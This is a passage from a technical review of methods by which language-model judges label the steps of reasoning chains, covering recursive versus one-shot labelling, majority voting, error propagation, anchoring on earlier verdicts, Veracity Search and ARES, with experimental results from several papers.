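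An ensemble avoids having to choose an order by training several chains with random orders and taking a vote on each label. In *Scalable Multi-Output Label Prediction*, Read, Martino and colleagues (2015) compared ten voting chains with the best of all 720 possible orders and with separate classifiers. On the music data, accuracy was 0.588 for the ensemble, 0.580 for the best order and 0.517 for separate classifiers. On a set of labelled photographs, the figures were 0.698, 0.699 and 0.595. The researchers conclude that error propagation is "not always serious" and that an ensemble easily overcomes it.

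Their larger comparison also fits the theory about scores. They compared separate classifiers with the best of ten random chains on nine data sets. The chain had the higher exact match on eight, but the higher Hamming score on only three. Probst, Au and colleagues (2017), in *Multilabel Classification with R Package mlr*, found similar results on ten data sets. Chains usually did best on exact match, and no method was clearly best on Hamming error.

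Chains sometimes improve the Hamming score, even though *Efficient Monte Carlo Methods for Multi-Dimensional Learning with Classifier Chains* (2012) cites a proof that separate classifiers are optimal for it. The proof assumes that each classifier can learn the true probabilities. A simple classifier often can't, so modelling the links between labels can still help.

Read, Pfahringer and colleagues use two input bits to show how an earlier label can help a classifier predict a later one. A linear classifier can't compute the label "exactly one bit is 1" from the bits alone, but it can if it also receives the label "at least one bit is 1". They add that the earlier label helps stronger classifiers less, because those can compute the later label from the bits themselves.

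### How far the comparison holds for a prompted model

Like a classifier chain, a prompted judge that labels recursively chooses each label greedily and uses its own earlier predictions as input, although true labels would be more useful. The analysis of greedy choice therefore applies directly to the judge, as does the distinction between exact match and Hamming similarity.

The explanation from training data applies less well to a prompted judge. A classifier in a chain learned how much weight to give each earlier label from thousands of examples in which those labels were always right. Nobody trained the prompted judge on such a sequence, so theory can't predict how much weight it will give the word "incorrect" beside step 2. It may follow that label closely, or it may ignore the label and redo the subtraction. If the worked examples in its prompt contain only right labels, they also don't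 show a wrong one being overridden.

This also limits the remedies. Nested stacking changes the training data, so it can't be applied directly to a judge that works from a prompt alone, though developers could fine-tune a judge on its own earlier labels. Labelling steps in random orders is also awkward, because step 4 of the egg solution makes little sense before step 3. A recursive judge usually sees the solution only up to the current step, whereas every classifier in a chain sees the whole item.

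A prompted judge also uses the same model at every step, while a chain has a separate classifier for each label. A single misunderstanding can therefore cause wrong labels at several steps, even if no wrong label affects a later one. A rise in errors along the solution is weaker evidence of spreading here than in the experiment by Senge and colleagues. They could average out the difficulty of individual labels by shuffling their order, but the steps of a solution have a fixed order, and the later ones may be harder.

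Finally, a language model's probabilities may not satisfy the chain rule. Kim and colleagues note that the joint probability a model gives to a piece of text depends on the order of its parts. The same pair of labels can therefore get a different joint probability if the model labels step 2 before step 1.

### When voting helps

Majority voting can correct random mistakes. Suppose each vote on a step is right with probability 0.6, and the votes are independent. Out of 50 votes, an average of 30 are right, with a standard deviation of

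```
square root of (50 x 0.6 x 0.4) = 3.5
```

If 50 independent votes are each right with probability 0.6, most of them are right 90.2% of the time, and the vote is tied another 4% of the time. With only five votes, the majority is right 68% of the time. Voting magnifies errors in the same way. If each vote is right with probability 0.4, most of the 50 votes are right less than 6% of the time.

Independence here is between votes on the same step, so the labels within one set can still influence one another. Voting can undo some of the spreading. In the spreading model with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, a single label at step 10 is right 55% of the time. If a judge draws 50 separate sets of labels and its mistakes begin at different places in each, the majority label at step 10 is right about 73% of the time.

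The result also depends on whether the program counts votes for each step or for complete label sets. Dembczyński, Waegeman and Hüllermeier point out that drawing many label sets from a chain gives an estimate of the whole distribution, which a program can use for either score. In the two-step example, voting on each step tends to give (1,1), the best choice for Hamming similarity, while voting on complete sets tends to give (0,1), the best choice for exact match.

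The vote also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, about 60% of the samples in that example label step 1 correct and 67% label step 2 correct. At 0.5, the setting that Kim and colleagues used for voting, the shares would be 69% and 59%. Near zero, almost every sample is the greedy answer (1,0), so 50 votes give no more information than one.

Random sampling doesn't remove a bias that the samples share. A judge that misreads "$2 each" as $2 a dozen will reject step 5 of the egg solution in nearly every sample. Suppose the judge's votes are right 90% of the time on five-eighths of the steps and 10% of the time on the rest. The average accuracy of a single vote is still 0.6. A majority vote of 50 samples gets almost all of the first group of steps right and almost all of the rest wrong, so its accuracy is 0.625, only 0.025 higher than that of a single vote.

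Voting can even lower accuracy. If each vote is right 90% of the time on half of the steps and 30% of the time on the other half, a single vote is again right 60% of the time on average, but the majority of many votes is right on only about half of the steps. As votes are added, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of steps on which a single vote is more likely right than wrong.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much correlation costs. If any two votes have a correlation of r, then M votes average out random error about as well as

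```
M / (1 + (M - 1) x r)
```

independent ones. For 50 votes and r = 0.2, this is 50 / 10.8, or fewer than five. Using different models or prompts may lower r, whereas drawing more samples from the same judge leaves it unchanged. Correlated votes are one possible reason why Kim and colleagues gained so little from 50 samples.

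## Controlled comparison of recursive, one-shot and majority-vote labelling

Kim and colleagues compared recursive, one-shot and majority-vote labelling on solutions in which they had planted the errors themselves, so they knew the true label of every step. These procedures were baselines for their own method, which searches over complete sets of labels and scored higher than all of them.

### Solutions with planted errors

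The experiment used 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. ProntoQA generates logic puzzles about invented creatures. One puzzle states, among other things, that jompuses are overcast and that Polly is a jompus, and asks whether Polly is overcast. The invented words prevent a model from relying on remembered facts. A proof applies one to five deduction rules, called hops, and has three to about 13 steps. To corrupt a proof, a program negated about half of its statements, so that "Polly is a jompus" became "Polly is not a jompus".

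CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where to find wild cats. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation of each correct answer, and the program negated each statement with probability one half. For the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions, and the program changed the numbers in about half the steps by adding 1, subtracting 1, doubling them or halving them. The researchers assumed that everything GPT-4.1 wrote was correct before the program altered it.

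The reference label records only whether the program altered a step. The paper prints a corrupted solution to the egg problem, given here in shortened form:

```
1. Eggs laid: 17                 incorrect
2. Left after breakfast: 12      incorrect
3. Left after baking: 10         incorrect
4. Eggs to sell: 9               correct
5. Price per egg: $1             incorrect
6. Eggs times price: $18         correct
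7. Check, 9 x $2: $18            correct
```

Step 4 counts as correct because the original solution also had 9 there, even though the line above it now gives 10. The planted errors therefore never spread through the solution, so errors could spread only through the judge's labels. But this scoring penalizes a judge that checks each line against the earlier ones, because such a judge has good reason to reject steps 4 and 6.

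### The four prompts

The judges were four small open models: Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B. Every prompt contained the problem, the correct final answer and the same five worked demonstrations.

The comparison used the recursive, one-shot and 50-sample voting procedures described earlier. It also included a reasoning-first version of one-shot labelling, in which the judge wrote an explanation before listing its labels.

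Showing the judge the final answer makes the last step easy to label. If the judge is told that "Polly is overcast" is true, it can label a last step that repeats or denies this without using the proof. On a five-step solution, a judge that got the last label this way and guessed the rest would score (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.6 on average.

### Scores

The table gives the mean Hamming similarity. Because about half of the steps are wrong, tossing a coin for each label would score about 0.5.

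| Dataset | Judge | Recursive | One-shot | Reasoning first | 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | Qwen-4B | 0.691 | 0.590 | 0.591 | 0.603 |
| | Qwen-8B | 0.667 | 0.683 | 0.384 | 0.692 |
| | Llama-3B | 0.538 | 0.506 | 0.459 | 0.514 |
| | Llama-8B | 0.471 | 0.530 | 0.515 | 0.536 |
| GSM8K | Qwen-4B | 0.540 | 0.620 | 0.614 | 0.623 |
| | Qwen-8B | 0.617 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.654 |
| | Llama-3B | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.496 | 0.566 |
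| | Llama-8B | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.496 | 0.553 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen-4B | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.695 | 0.521 |
| | Qwen-8B | 0.509 | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.533 |
| | Llama-3B | 0.505 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| | Llama-8B | 0.506 | 0.503 | 0.535 | 0.505 |

No procedure is best in every row. Recursive labelling beats one-shot labelling in seven rows and loses in five, but four of its wins are by 0.003 or less. Over all 12 rows, recursive labelling averages 0.566 and one-shot labelling 0.564. With Qwen-4B, recursive labelling is ahead by 0.101 on ProntoQA and 0.090 on CommonsenseQA, but behind by 0.080 on GSM8K. With Llama-8B, it is behind by 0.059 on ProntoQA. Sampling noise can't explain gaps this large, since with 1,000 solutions the standard error of each mean is below 0.01.

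Several rows provide little evidence about recursive labelling because the judge could hardly do the task, and a wrong earlier label can't lower the accuracy much if the judge is already guessing. On CommonsenseQA, both Llama models score about 0.5 with almost every prompt, so they apparently didn't even use the final answer. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.22 across solutions, as expected for five-step solutions if the labels were unrelated to the truth (0.5 / √5 = 0.22).

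Some judges may have given nearly the same label to every step. The three ProntoQA proofs printed in the paper each have six false steps out of 11, so a judge that accepted every step would score 5/11 = 0.45 on each. Llama-8B's recursive score was close to that, at 0.471 with a standard deviation of only 0.057. The judge could have been copying its earlier labels, which would be a form of spreading, or it could have favoured "true" regardless of them. Llama-3B scored a similar 0.459, with a standard deviation of 0.041, when it reasoned first and gave all its labels in one response, so this pattern does not require recursive prompts.

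Majority voting over 50 samples never raised or lowered the one-shot score by more than 0.014, as expected if the samples shared most of their mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) likewise reports that juries of repeated samples add little when the samples' errors are correlated.

Reasoning first produced both the highest score in the table, 0.695, and the lowest, 0.384. The lowest score is far enough below 0.5 to suggest a systematic fault, such as inverted or missing labels, rather than just a hard task.

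### Early errors, late errors and longer proofs

In the main comparison, errors could fall anywhere in the proof. Kim and colleagues also tested Qwen-8B on 100 five-hop proofs with errors only in the first half, only in the second half, or spread evenly throughout.

| Errors | Hamming, recursive | Hamming, one-shot | Exact match, recursive | Exact match, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.768 | 0.857 | 0.260 | 0.000 |
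| Spread evenly | 0.679 | 0.678 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Second half | 0.707 | 0.684 | 0.030 | 0.000 |

With early errors, the two measures favour different procedures. The one-shot judge made at least one mistake on every proof but only about 1.6 on average, assuming 11 steps. The recursive judge labelled 26 proofs perfectly and did much worse on the other 74, where its Hamming similarity averaged

```
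(0.768 - 0.260) / 0.740 = 0.69
```

or about 3.5 mistakes per proof. Theory predicts such a concentration of mistakes when each label depends on the one before. Proofs that differ in difficulty would produce it too.

When the errors fill the first half, the correct labels are all "false" and then all "true". After the first label, all but one match the label before them, so a recursive judge can gain a lot from its earlier labels. The labels are just as regular when the errors fill the second half, but there the recursive judge got only three proofs entirely right. It may have switched more easily from "false" to "true" than from "true" to "false". Measuring accuracy at each position would help to test this.

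The experiment on proof length used 100 proofs at each length from one to five hops. Hamming similarity barely changed with length for any procedure. If wrong labels strongly affected later ones, the recursive judge should have done worse on longer proofs. In the spreading model described earlier, with an error rate of 10% after a right label and 90% after a wrong one, agreement would fall from 0.83 on three steps to 0.67 on 11. This result is evidence against spreading on that scale, but it can't rule out a weaker effect, especially for judges that started near 0.5. Exact match fell with length, but it would fall even without spreading.

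### What the comparison leaves mixed together

A difference between the recursive and one-shot scores doesn't isolate the effect of earlier labels, because a one-shot judge also has its own earlier labels in its context. The procedures also differ in how many labels the judge produces per response and how much of the solution it receives.

Seeing the later steps can help a judge a lot. In the corrupted egg solution, step 7 multiplies 9 eggs by $2, and both numbers are right. A one-shot judge can use step 7 to reject the 10 eggs in step 3 and the price of $1 in step 5. A recursive judge has to label both of those steps before it sees step 7. This may be why one-shot labelling did better on GSM8K with both Qwen models.

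*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a comparison that varies what the judge sees, using 1,860 steps from 200 problems and a separate call for each step. The judge sees either the whole solution or only the problem and the step in question. It sees no earlier labels in either condition, so a difference in accuracy would have to come from the surrounding solution.

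The way the program planted the errors also limits how much earlier labels could help. On CommonsenseQA, it decided whether to negate each statement by a separate random draw, so once a judge has read the question and step 3, knowing the true label of step 2 doesn't help it work out whether the program altered step 3. Correct earlier labels could help only by showing the judge how to apply the labelling rule, for example that a step can be correct after a false one. Wrong labels can still mislead the judge. Errors in ordinary solutions often depend on one another, so earlier labels may be more useful there.

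The ProntoQA errors may not have been fully independent. The paper's appendix describes a separate draw for each statement, but the experiment on proof length negated half of the statements, and the printed proofs all have six false steps out of 11. If the number of errors is fixed, earlier labels carry a little information about later ones. With six false steps out of 11, the chance that the second step is false drops from 0.55 to 0.50 if the first is false.

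Kim and colleagues list the reliance on synthetic solutions as a limitation. A bigger gap for studying how errors spread is that they never gave the judge true earlier labels or deliberately wrong ones. When a recursive judge makes two mistakes in one proof, their data can't show whether the first caused the second.

### The missing control runs

The paper's template for the recursive prompt shows what such a run could look like. In the Polly puzzle, the template labels as "false" the premise that jompuses are overcast, although the puzzle states it as a fact. The template illustrates the prompt's format and isn't a logged result, so it isn't evidence that a judge made this mistake.

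The labels in the templates may be misplaced. The one-shot template for the egg problem shows the original, correct numbers beside a list that marks steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 as false. These are the reference labels for the corrupted version above. If the five demonstrations in the real prompts contained the same mismatch, it could have lowered every score in the comparison. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), accuracy fell by 49.5 points on one collection of items and by 60.6 on another when all the examples in a prompt had wrong labels.

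A control run would keep the puzzle and the three steps the same and change only the labels on steps 1 and 2:

```
                           no      true    one
                           labels  labels  wrong
1. Polly is a jompus.      -       true    true
2. Jompuses are overcast.  -       true    false
3. Polly is overcast.      ?       ?       ?
```

The correct label for step 3 is "true" in every column. If the judge accepts step 3 when given correct labels but rejects it when step 2 is mislabelled, the wrong label caused the mistake. The prompt has to include an instruction to label each statement for its own truth. If the rule were to reject every step with a bad premise, a judge that rejected step 3 would only be following instructions.

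A complete experiment would need at least these runs, repeated over many proofs and positions:

| Run | Labels beside the earlier steps | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | None | Accuracy from the steps alone |
| True labels | The reference labels | Upper limit on what earlier labels can add |
| One wrong label | The reference labels with one reversed | Harm from a single mistake |
| Own labels | The judge's earlier labels | Performance in normal use |
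| Placebo | A note such as "checked", with no verdict | Effect of the extra text |

With A for the accuracy on the step being judged, the main comparisons are

```
benefit of true labels   = A(true labels) - A(no labels)
harm of one wrong label  = A(true labels) - A(one wrong label)
net effect in normal use = A(own labels)  - A(no labels)
```

The net effect of earlier labels could be near zero even if right and wrong labels each had a large effect. A judge that gains 10 points from right labels and loses 10 from wrong ones would look unaffected in a comparison of total scores.

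The experimenter should do each run once with the later steps hidden and once with them shown, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the missing text. The experimenter should also vary which step gets the wrong label. If wrongly labelling a premise "incorrect" changes the judge's next label, but wrongly labelling an unrelated step "incorrect" doesn't, the judge is treating the label as evidence about the argument. If both have the same effect, the judge may only be repeating a recent word. Wrongly labelling a step "correct" needs its own run, because approving a false step may do more or less harm than rejecting a true one.

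### Experiments that do change earlier outputs

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on a different task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, so an early error did not automatically make later answers wrong.

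Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. For the smaller models, it was below its starting level even when the whole history was correct, so a run with true labels is needed to measure the effect of prompt length separately. Larger models were less affected by length, but no less affected by errors in their history. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that these models didn't refer to their earlier answers in their reasoning. If this carries over to step labels, a judge that reasons before each label might be less affected by its own mistakes, although adding numbers is much simpler than judging an argument.

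*Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) is the closest match to the missing runs, though it studies speech. Models label the emotion in a recording one chunk at a time, and the experimenters supply a correct or a wrong label for the previous chunk. On chunks that the models found ambiguous without any history, a correct previous label raised accuracy by between 17.2 and 40.9 percentage points, but a wrong one could do harm. On easy chunks, the previous label made almost no difference because the audio was clear enough by itself. The benefit of a correct label is probably larger here than it would be for planted errors in a proof, since a speaker's emotion often carries over from one chunk to the next.

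Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, planted wrong labels for the item being judged. GPT-4.1 sorted human-labelled marketing messages into three classes. On 219 messages, its accuracy was 76.3% without any history and 68.5% when the prompt contained a wrong label from a supposed earlier attempt. It switched to the planted label on 17 of the 167 messages that it had classified correctly without history. On another 222 messages, which an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it did not see that classifier's label and 11.3% when it did.

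The prompts with a planted label also said that the item was a revision, so the label may not account for the whole effect. Warning the judge to disregard the earlier verdict reduced the estimated loss of accuracy on the 219 messages to zero, while asking for step-by-step reasoning had no clear benefit. In a separate test on one summarisation task, which used scores from 0 to 5 instead of classes, neither instruction reduced the effect of a low earlier score. The experiment measures how readily a judge accepts an earlier verdict on the same item, whereas a recursive judge reads verdicts on other steps and so has less reason to copy them.

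*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts on other items change a model's answer. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after five to 50 earlier questions answered mostly "yes", mostly "no" or half and half. The history changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. Relative to the spread of the scores, the shift was more than twice as large on items about which the model had been most uncertain. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as 50. If the same holds for step labels, a judge could be affected after only a few steps.

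Temkit's interpretation of the average shift of about five percentage points as a pull towards "no" is doubtful. By the paper's formula, the negative score after mostly "no" histories means that "no" became less common. In a follow-up on code review with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, both kinds of history made "yes" more likely. The experiment also varied the mix of earlier answers, not whether they were right. Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were used in both this experiment and the step-labelling comparison, had shifts with opposite signs. The effect of a judge's history may therefore differ between models, which would fit the finding that neither recursive nor one-shot labelling was consistently better.

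*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted notes about the verdict into the material given to judges of AI agents. Notes attributed to an earlier AI judge had a substantial effect, though a smaller one than notes attributed to an expert. Notes that named a source but gave no verdict had about the same effect as a placebo of the same length, so the judges were responding to the verdict itself. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success. If step labels work the same way, a recursive judge that wrongly rejects a sound step will do more damage to its later labels than one that accepts a faulty step.

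## Searching over complete sets of labels instead of fixing them in order

In *Search-Based Correction of Reasoning Chains for Language Models*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that they first called Search Corrector and later renamed Veracity Search. Unlike recursive labelling, it can change a label after assigning it. It starts with a complete set of labels and tries changing them one at a time, using a score to decide which changes to keep.

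### Scoring labels with the known answer

The method treats the labels as hidden variables, which are not observed directly but are related to something known, here the right final answer. A model should assign that answer a higher probability when a solution's false steps are marked "incorrect" than when they are marked "correct", so the method searches for labels that raise this probability.

Write x for the problem, z for the solution, y* for the known right answer and v for a complete set of labels. The score, which Kim and colleagues call a proxy reward, is

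```
R(v) = P(v, y* | x, z)
     = P(v | x, z) x P(y* | x, z, v)
```

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the labels given the solution. The second is the probability it assigns to the right answer given both the solution and the labels. The program computes both by putting the problem, solution, labels and answer into one text and running the model over it once, without generating any new text.

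Dividing R(v) by the sum of the scores of all 2^N possible sets would give the probability of v given the known answer. That sum takes a lot of computation for long solutions, but it is the same for every set, so the program can compare two sets by the ratio of their scores.

This score suits labels that record whether a statement is true. In the egg solution, step 4 gives the woman's earnings as $16. Labelling it "correct" because it follows from step 3 would make the right answer, $18, less probable. The score therefore favours rejecting steps 3 and 4 along with step 2, and the target labels are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1.

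### One flip at a time

In each iteration, the program picks a step at random, reverses its label and scores the new set. It accepts the change with probability

```
min(1, (R(new) / R(old))^(1/T))
```

This is the Metropolis rule, a standard way to explore many possibilities. The program always accepts a change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. T is the temperature of the search, which is separate from the sampling temperature of the language model. In the main experiments, the program ran 200 iterations and lowered T steadily from 2.0 to 1.0, which made it less likely to accept worse sets as the search went on.

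Suppose the current labels accept the faulty subtraction in step 2 of the egg solution, and the program proposes to reject it. With made-up probabilities:

| Labels | P(labels) | P($18 after these labels) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| New: 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.048 |

The ratio is 0.048 / 0.030 = 1.6, so the program accepts the change. The new labels are less probable than the old ones on their own, but they make the right answer twice as probable. If the program later proposed to undo the change, the ratio would be 0.625. The program would accept with probability 0.79 at T = 2, 0.625 at T = 1 and only 0.009 at T = 0.1.

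Accepting worse sets lets the search leave a set that no single flip would improve. In the earlier two-step example, greedy choice produced (1,0), which has probability 0.33, instead of (0,1), which has 0.40. If those probabilities were the scores, either single flip from (1,0) would lower the score, since (1,1) has 0.27 and (0,0) has 0. A search that accepted only improvements would therefore never leave (1,0). At T = 1, the program accepts a proposed move to (1,1) with probability 0.27 / 0.33 = 0.82, and from there it always accepts a proposed move to (0,1).

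The program can therefore revise an early label. In an 11-step proof, it proposes flipping each label about 18 times over 200 iterations. When it flips the first label, the new score includes the probabilities of all ten later labels and of the answer, so these count as evidence about step 1. A recursive judge labels step 1 before any later labels exist, so it can't use them.

A search that flips one label at a time can still get stuck when two wrong labels agree with each other. In one printed puzzle, numpuses are not wooden and the right answer is that Max is not wooden either, but the search accepted both "Numpuses are wooden" and "Max is wooden", the last two steps of the proof. It may have kept both because flipping only one would make the labels inconsistent, or the wrong pair may simply have scored higher than the right one. To see whether this problem was common, Kim and colleagues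 let the program flip up to three neighbouring labels at once. With Qwen-4B, accuracy rose by 0.008 on ProntoQA and 0.007 on CommonsenseQA and fell by 0.007 on GSM8K, so flipping one label at a time seems to lose little accuracy.

### Accuracy and cost

The search labelled the same corrupted solutions as the prompted judges. The table gives its mean Hamming similarity.

| Judge | ProntoQA | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
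|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | 0.910 | 0.711 | 0.935 |
| Qwen-8B | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.931 |
| Llama-3B | 0.948 | 0.614 | 0.836 |
| Llama-8B | 0.964 | 0.646 | 0.903 |

It beat the best prompted procedure in every case, by 0.22 to 0.43 on ProntoQA and 0.24 to 0.37 on CommonsenseQA, but only by 0.05 to 0.09 on GSM8K. The difference in exact match was larger. On five-hop ProntoQA proofs, Qwen-8B got every label right in 72% to 81% of cases, depending on where the errors were, while recursive labelling did so in at most 26%.

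Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker GSM8K results to the kind of error they inserted. In a logic puzzle, rejecting "Polly is not a jompus" also reveals the true statement, but in a maths problem, rejecting "10 eggs remain" does not reveal that the number is 9. The model has to redo the calculation before the label can help it predict the answer. The score is also poor at detecting errors that barely affect the answer. In a problem about a house that cost $80,000, the search accepted a step giving the price as $80,001 and labelled the other eight steps correctly.

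The method depends on better labels getting higher scores. To check this, Kim and colleagues scored all 128 possible sets of labels for seven-step solutions and correlated the scores with Hamming similarity to the correct labels. Over 100 problems per dataset, the average correlation was between 0.56 and 0.74 on ProntoQA and between 0.67 and 0.79 on CommonsenseQA, depending on the judge. So the score generally rises as the labels improve, though a correlation over all 128 sets doesn't guarantee that the correct set scores highest. On both datasets, the judge with the weakest correlation also had the lowest search accuracy. The check did not include GSM8K, where the search did worst.

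Larger models tend to score better. On ProntoQA, Qwen3 1.7B reached only 0.713, compared with 0.910 for the 4B version. The 14B version reached 0.980 on CommonsenseQA.

With Qwen-4B on one graphics card, 100 iterations took 7.3 seconds on average for solutions with three steps and 13.1 seconds for those with 11. The time less than doubled while the number of possible sets of labels grew from 8 to 2,048. The program saves computation by storing the model's processing of the problem and solution, which never change, and by reprocessing only the part of the label list that follows a flip.

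For short solutions, a program could score every possible set of labels and choose among them directly, without a search. A five-step explanation has only 32 sets, and scoring them all would take far fewer than 200 passes.

### Where the gain comes from

The improvement may come from the search's starting point rather than from the freedom to revise labels. To choose its starting labels, the program goes through the steps in order, tries both labels for each step, and keeps the one that gives the higher joint probability of the labels so far and the right answer. In this first pass, it fixes each label before moving to the next step, exactly as recursive labelling does.

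On five-hop ProntoQA proofs with Qwen-4B, this starting set alone was more accurate than the prompted judges. Kim and colleagues count it as a single sample, although it takes two scores per step, or 22 for an 11-step proof. Further search raised accuracy until about 100 samples.

The prompted judges also had the right answer, so access to it can't explain the difference. What changes is its position. The recursive judge reads the answer first and then chooses a label. The starting pass places the answer after the labels and measures how well the two go together. If the model's probabilities were consistent, both procedures would choose the same label, because

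```
P(label | answer) = P(label, answer) / P(answer)
```

and P(answer) is the same whichever label the program tries. Language models' probabilities often aren't consistent, however. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites evidence that they violate even the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

Kim and colleagues hypothesise that a model can recognise labels that fit the right answer even when it can't reliably produce them. That would explain why the order matters. The format may matter too, since the prompted judges had to write their labels as a structured list, whereas the search only reads probabilities for labels the program supplies.

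Ablations that changed one part of the method at a time, run on 100 ProntoQA problems, show that revising labels helps. The search beat both random flipping and a procedure in which the model proposes many complete sets of labels and the program keeps the best. Choosing the set with the best score is of limited use if none of the proposed sets is close to correct. Lowering the temperature from 2 to 0.1 during the search worked slightly better than holding it at 1, while holding it at 0.1 left the search stuck. The greedy start greatly reduced the number of samples needed.

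The scoring rule therefore appears to matter at least as much as being able to revise labels. A cleaner test would use one prompt format and compare all four combinations of placing the answer before or after the labels and fixing the labels in order or allowing revision.

### Training a judge on the search's labels

The search can label a problem's steps only when the answer is known, so Kim and colleagues used it to produce training data for a judge that doesn't need the answer. They call this method Amortized Veracity Inference. They ran the search on 5,000 four-hop ProntoQA proofs and fine-tuned Qwen-4B and Qwen-8B to predict the resulting labels. The trained judge's prompt gives the answer as "Unknown", and the judge labels all steps in a single response. Each pass through the training data took 16 minutes for the smaller model and 24 for the larger, and accuracy stopped improving after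 one pass.

After training only on four-hop proofs, Qwen-8B scored 0.956 on three-hop proofs and 0.955 on five-hop proofs. One-shot labelling without the training scored 0.663 and 0.665. On four-hop proofs, Qwen-8B scored 0.967 and Qwen-4B scored 0.921, according to Wizwand's *Veracity Inference on PRONTOQA 4-hop (test)*, a page that collects results from papers. Each test used 100 proofs.

The trained judge is about as accurate as the search that it was trained on, even though it isn't given the answer. This is possible because a ProntoQA puzzle contains every fact needed to check the proof. Like any one-shot judge, it can't revise its labels. Fixing labels in order evidently doesn't prevent high accuracy on these proofs if the judge has learned the task and can see the whole solution.

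### Clues left by the planted errors

The high scores on ProntoQA and CommonsenseQA may partly reflect how the program planted the errors. Negating a statement often left an obvious trace in its wording. One corrupted step reads "not Brimpuses are grimpuses", and some false steps in the printed CommonsenseQA examples begin with "Not true:", "False:" or "Incorrect:".

Veracity Search got 29 of the 33 labels right in the three ProntoQA proofs that the paper prints. Simply rejecting every step that contains the word "not" would get 31 right. On the proof about Max, the search gives the same labels as this rule would, including the two mistakes at the end, where the true statement is the one containing "not".

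Three proofs are too few to show that the search relied on this clue, and the prompted judges gained little from the same wording. However, fine-tuning could easily train a judge to detect "not", and that rule would work equally well on proofs of any length. Success on unseen lengths is therefore weak evidence that the trained judge checks the logic. The changed numbers in GSM8K give no such clue, which may be another reason for the lower scores there.

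Kim and colleagues also tested the search on naturally occurring errors, using solutions that Qwen3 4B wrote to ProntoQA and CommonsenseQA problems. GPT-4.1 supplied the reference labels for 1,000 test solutions from each dataset.

| Dataset | Hamming, search | Hamming, one-shot | Exact match, search | Exact match, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

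The search keeps a clear lead without the artificial negations, but these figures measure agreement with another language model, GPT-4.1, whose mistakes count as correct labels. The one-shot judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 74% of the ProntoQA labels but matched all of its labels on almost no solutions. This is odd, because random mistakes would leave some short solutions entirely right. The one-shot judge may therefore have had a systematic fault, such as always rejecting a certain kind of step, which would exaggerate the search's advantage.

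### Dependence on a known answer

A judge trained on the search's labels can work without a known answer, but the search that produces those labels needs one for every problem. This limits the search to subjects with answer keys and excludes most proofs. Even a known answer may give no information about a particular mistake. In the violin-mute solution, for example, marking the false step as incorrect may not make the right answer more probable.

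Internal Coherence Maximization, introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), revises labels without known answers. It labels a whole dataset at once and searches for a set in which each label can be predicted from the others. In the version for large datasets, a model first labels every example, and the program divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a model on the labels of the other groups, uses that model to relabel the group, and repairs any logical contradictions. It repeats the process several times, so a wrong label from the first round can change later.

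*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

```
sum over all examples n of  log2 P(label n | all the other labels)
```

The chain rule, by contrast, predicts each label only from those before it. According to the paper, the two approaches nearly agree when there are many examples that depend only weakly on one another. A single solution has few steps, and they often depend strongly on one another, so the choice of approach could matter more in that case. Mutual prediction also doesn't check the labels against the known answer, and a set of labels can be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

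## Experiments with planted errors that spread through a chain

Kim et al. planted errors but left the later steps unchanged, so the errors did not spread. You et al. made errors spread by removing a rule that a chain of reasoning needs. This makes the step that uses the rule unsound, along with every step that relies on that step. To catch such errors, they designed Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability (ARES), a procedure that judges each claim using only claims it has already accepted. Unlike Veracity Search, ARES does not need a known answer.

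### Keeping and dropping premises

ARES separates base claims, which the problem supplies, from derived claims, which are the steps of the solution. A language model serves as an entailment model, estimating the probability that a claim follows from a set of premises. In one of the paper's examples, the premises are that Sarah puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk at sunset, and the claim that she is going for an evening run might get a probability of 0.85. In practice, the model picks one of seven phrases from "Very Unlikely" to "Very Likely", which the program converts to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

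A single run goes through the solution once:

1. The program keeps each base claim with a fixed probability p, which was 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. The entailment model estimates how likely it is that the kept claims entail the first step, and the program records the estimate.
3. The program keeps that step as a premise with the probability it has just recorded. If the estimate was 0.4, the step survives in 40% of runs.
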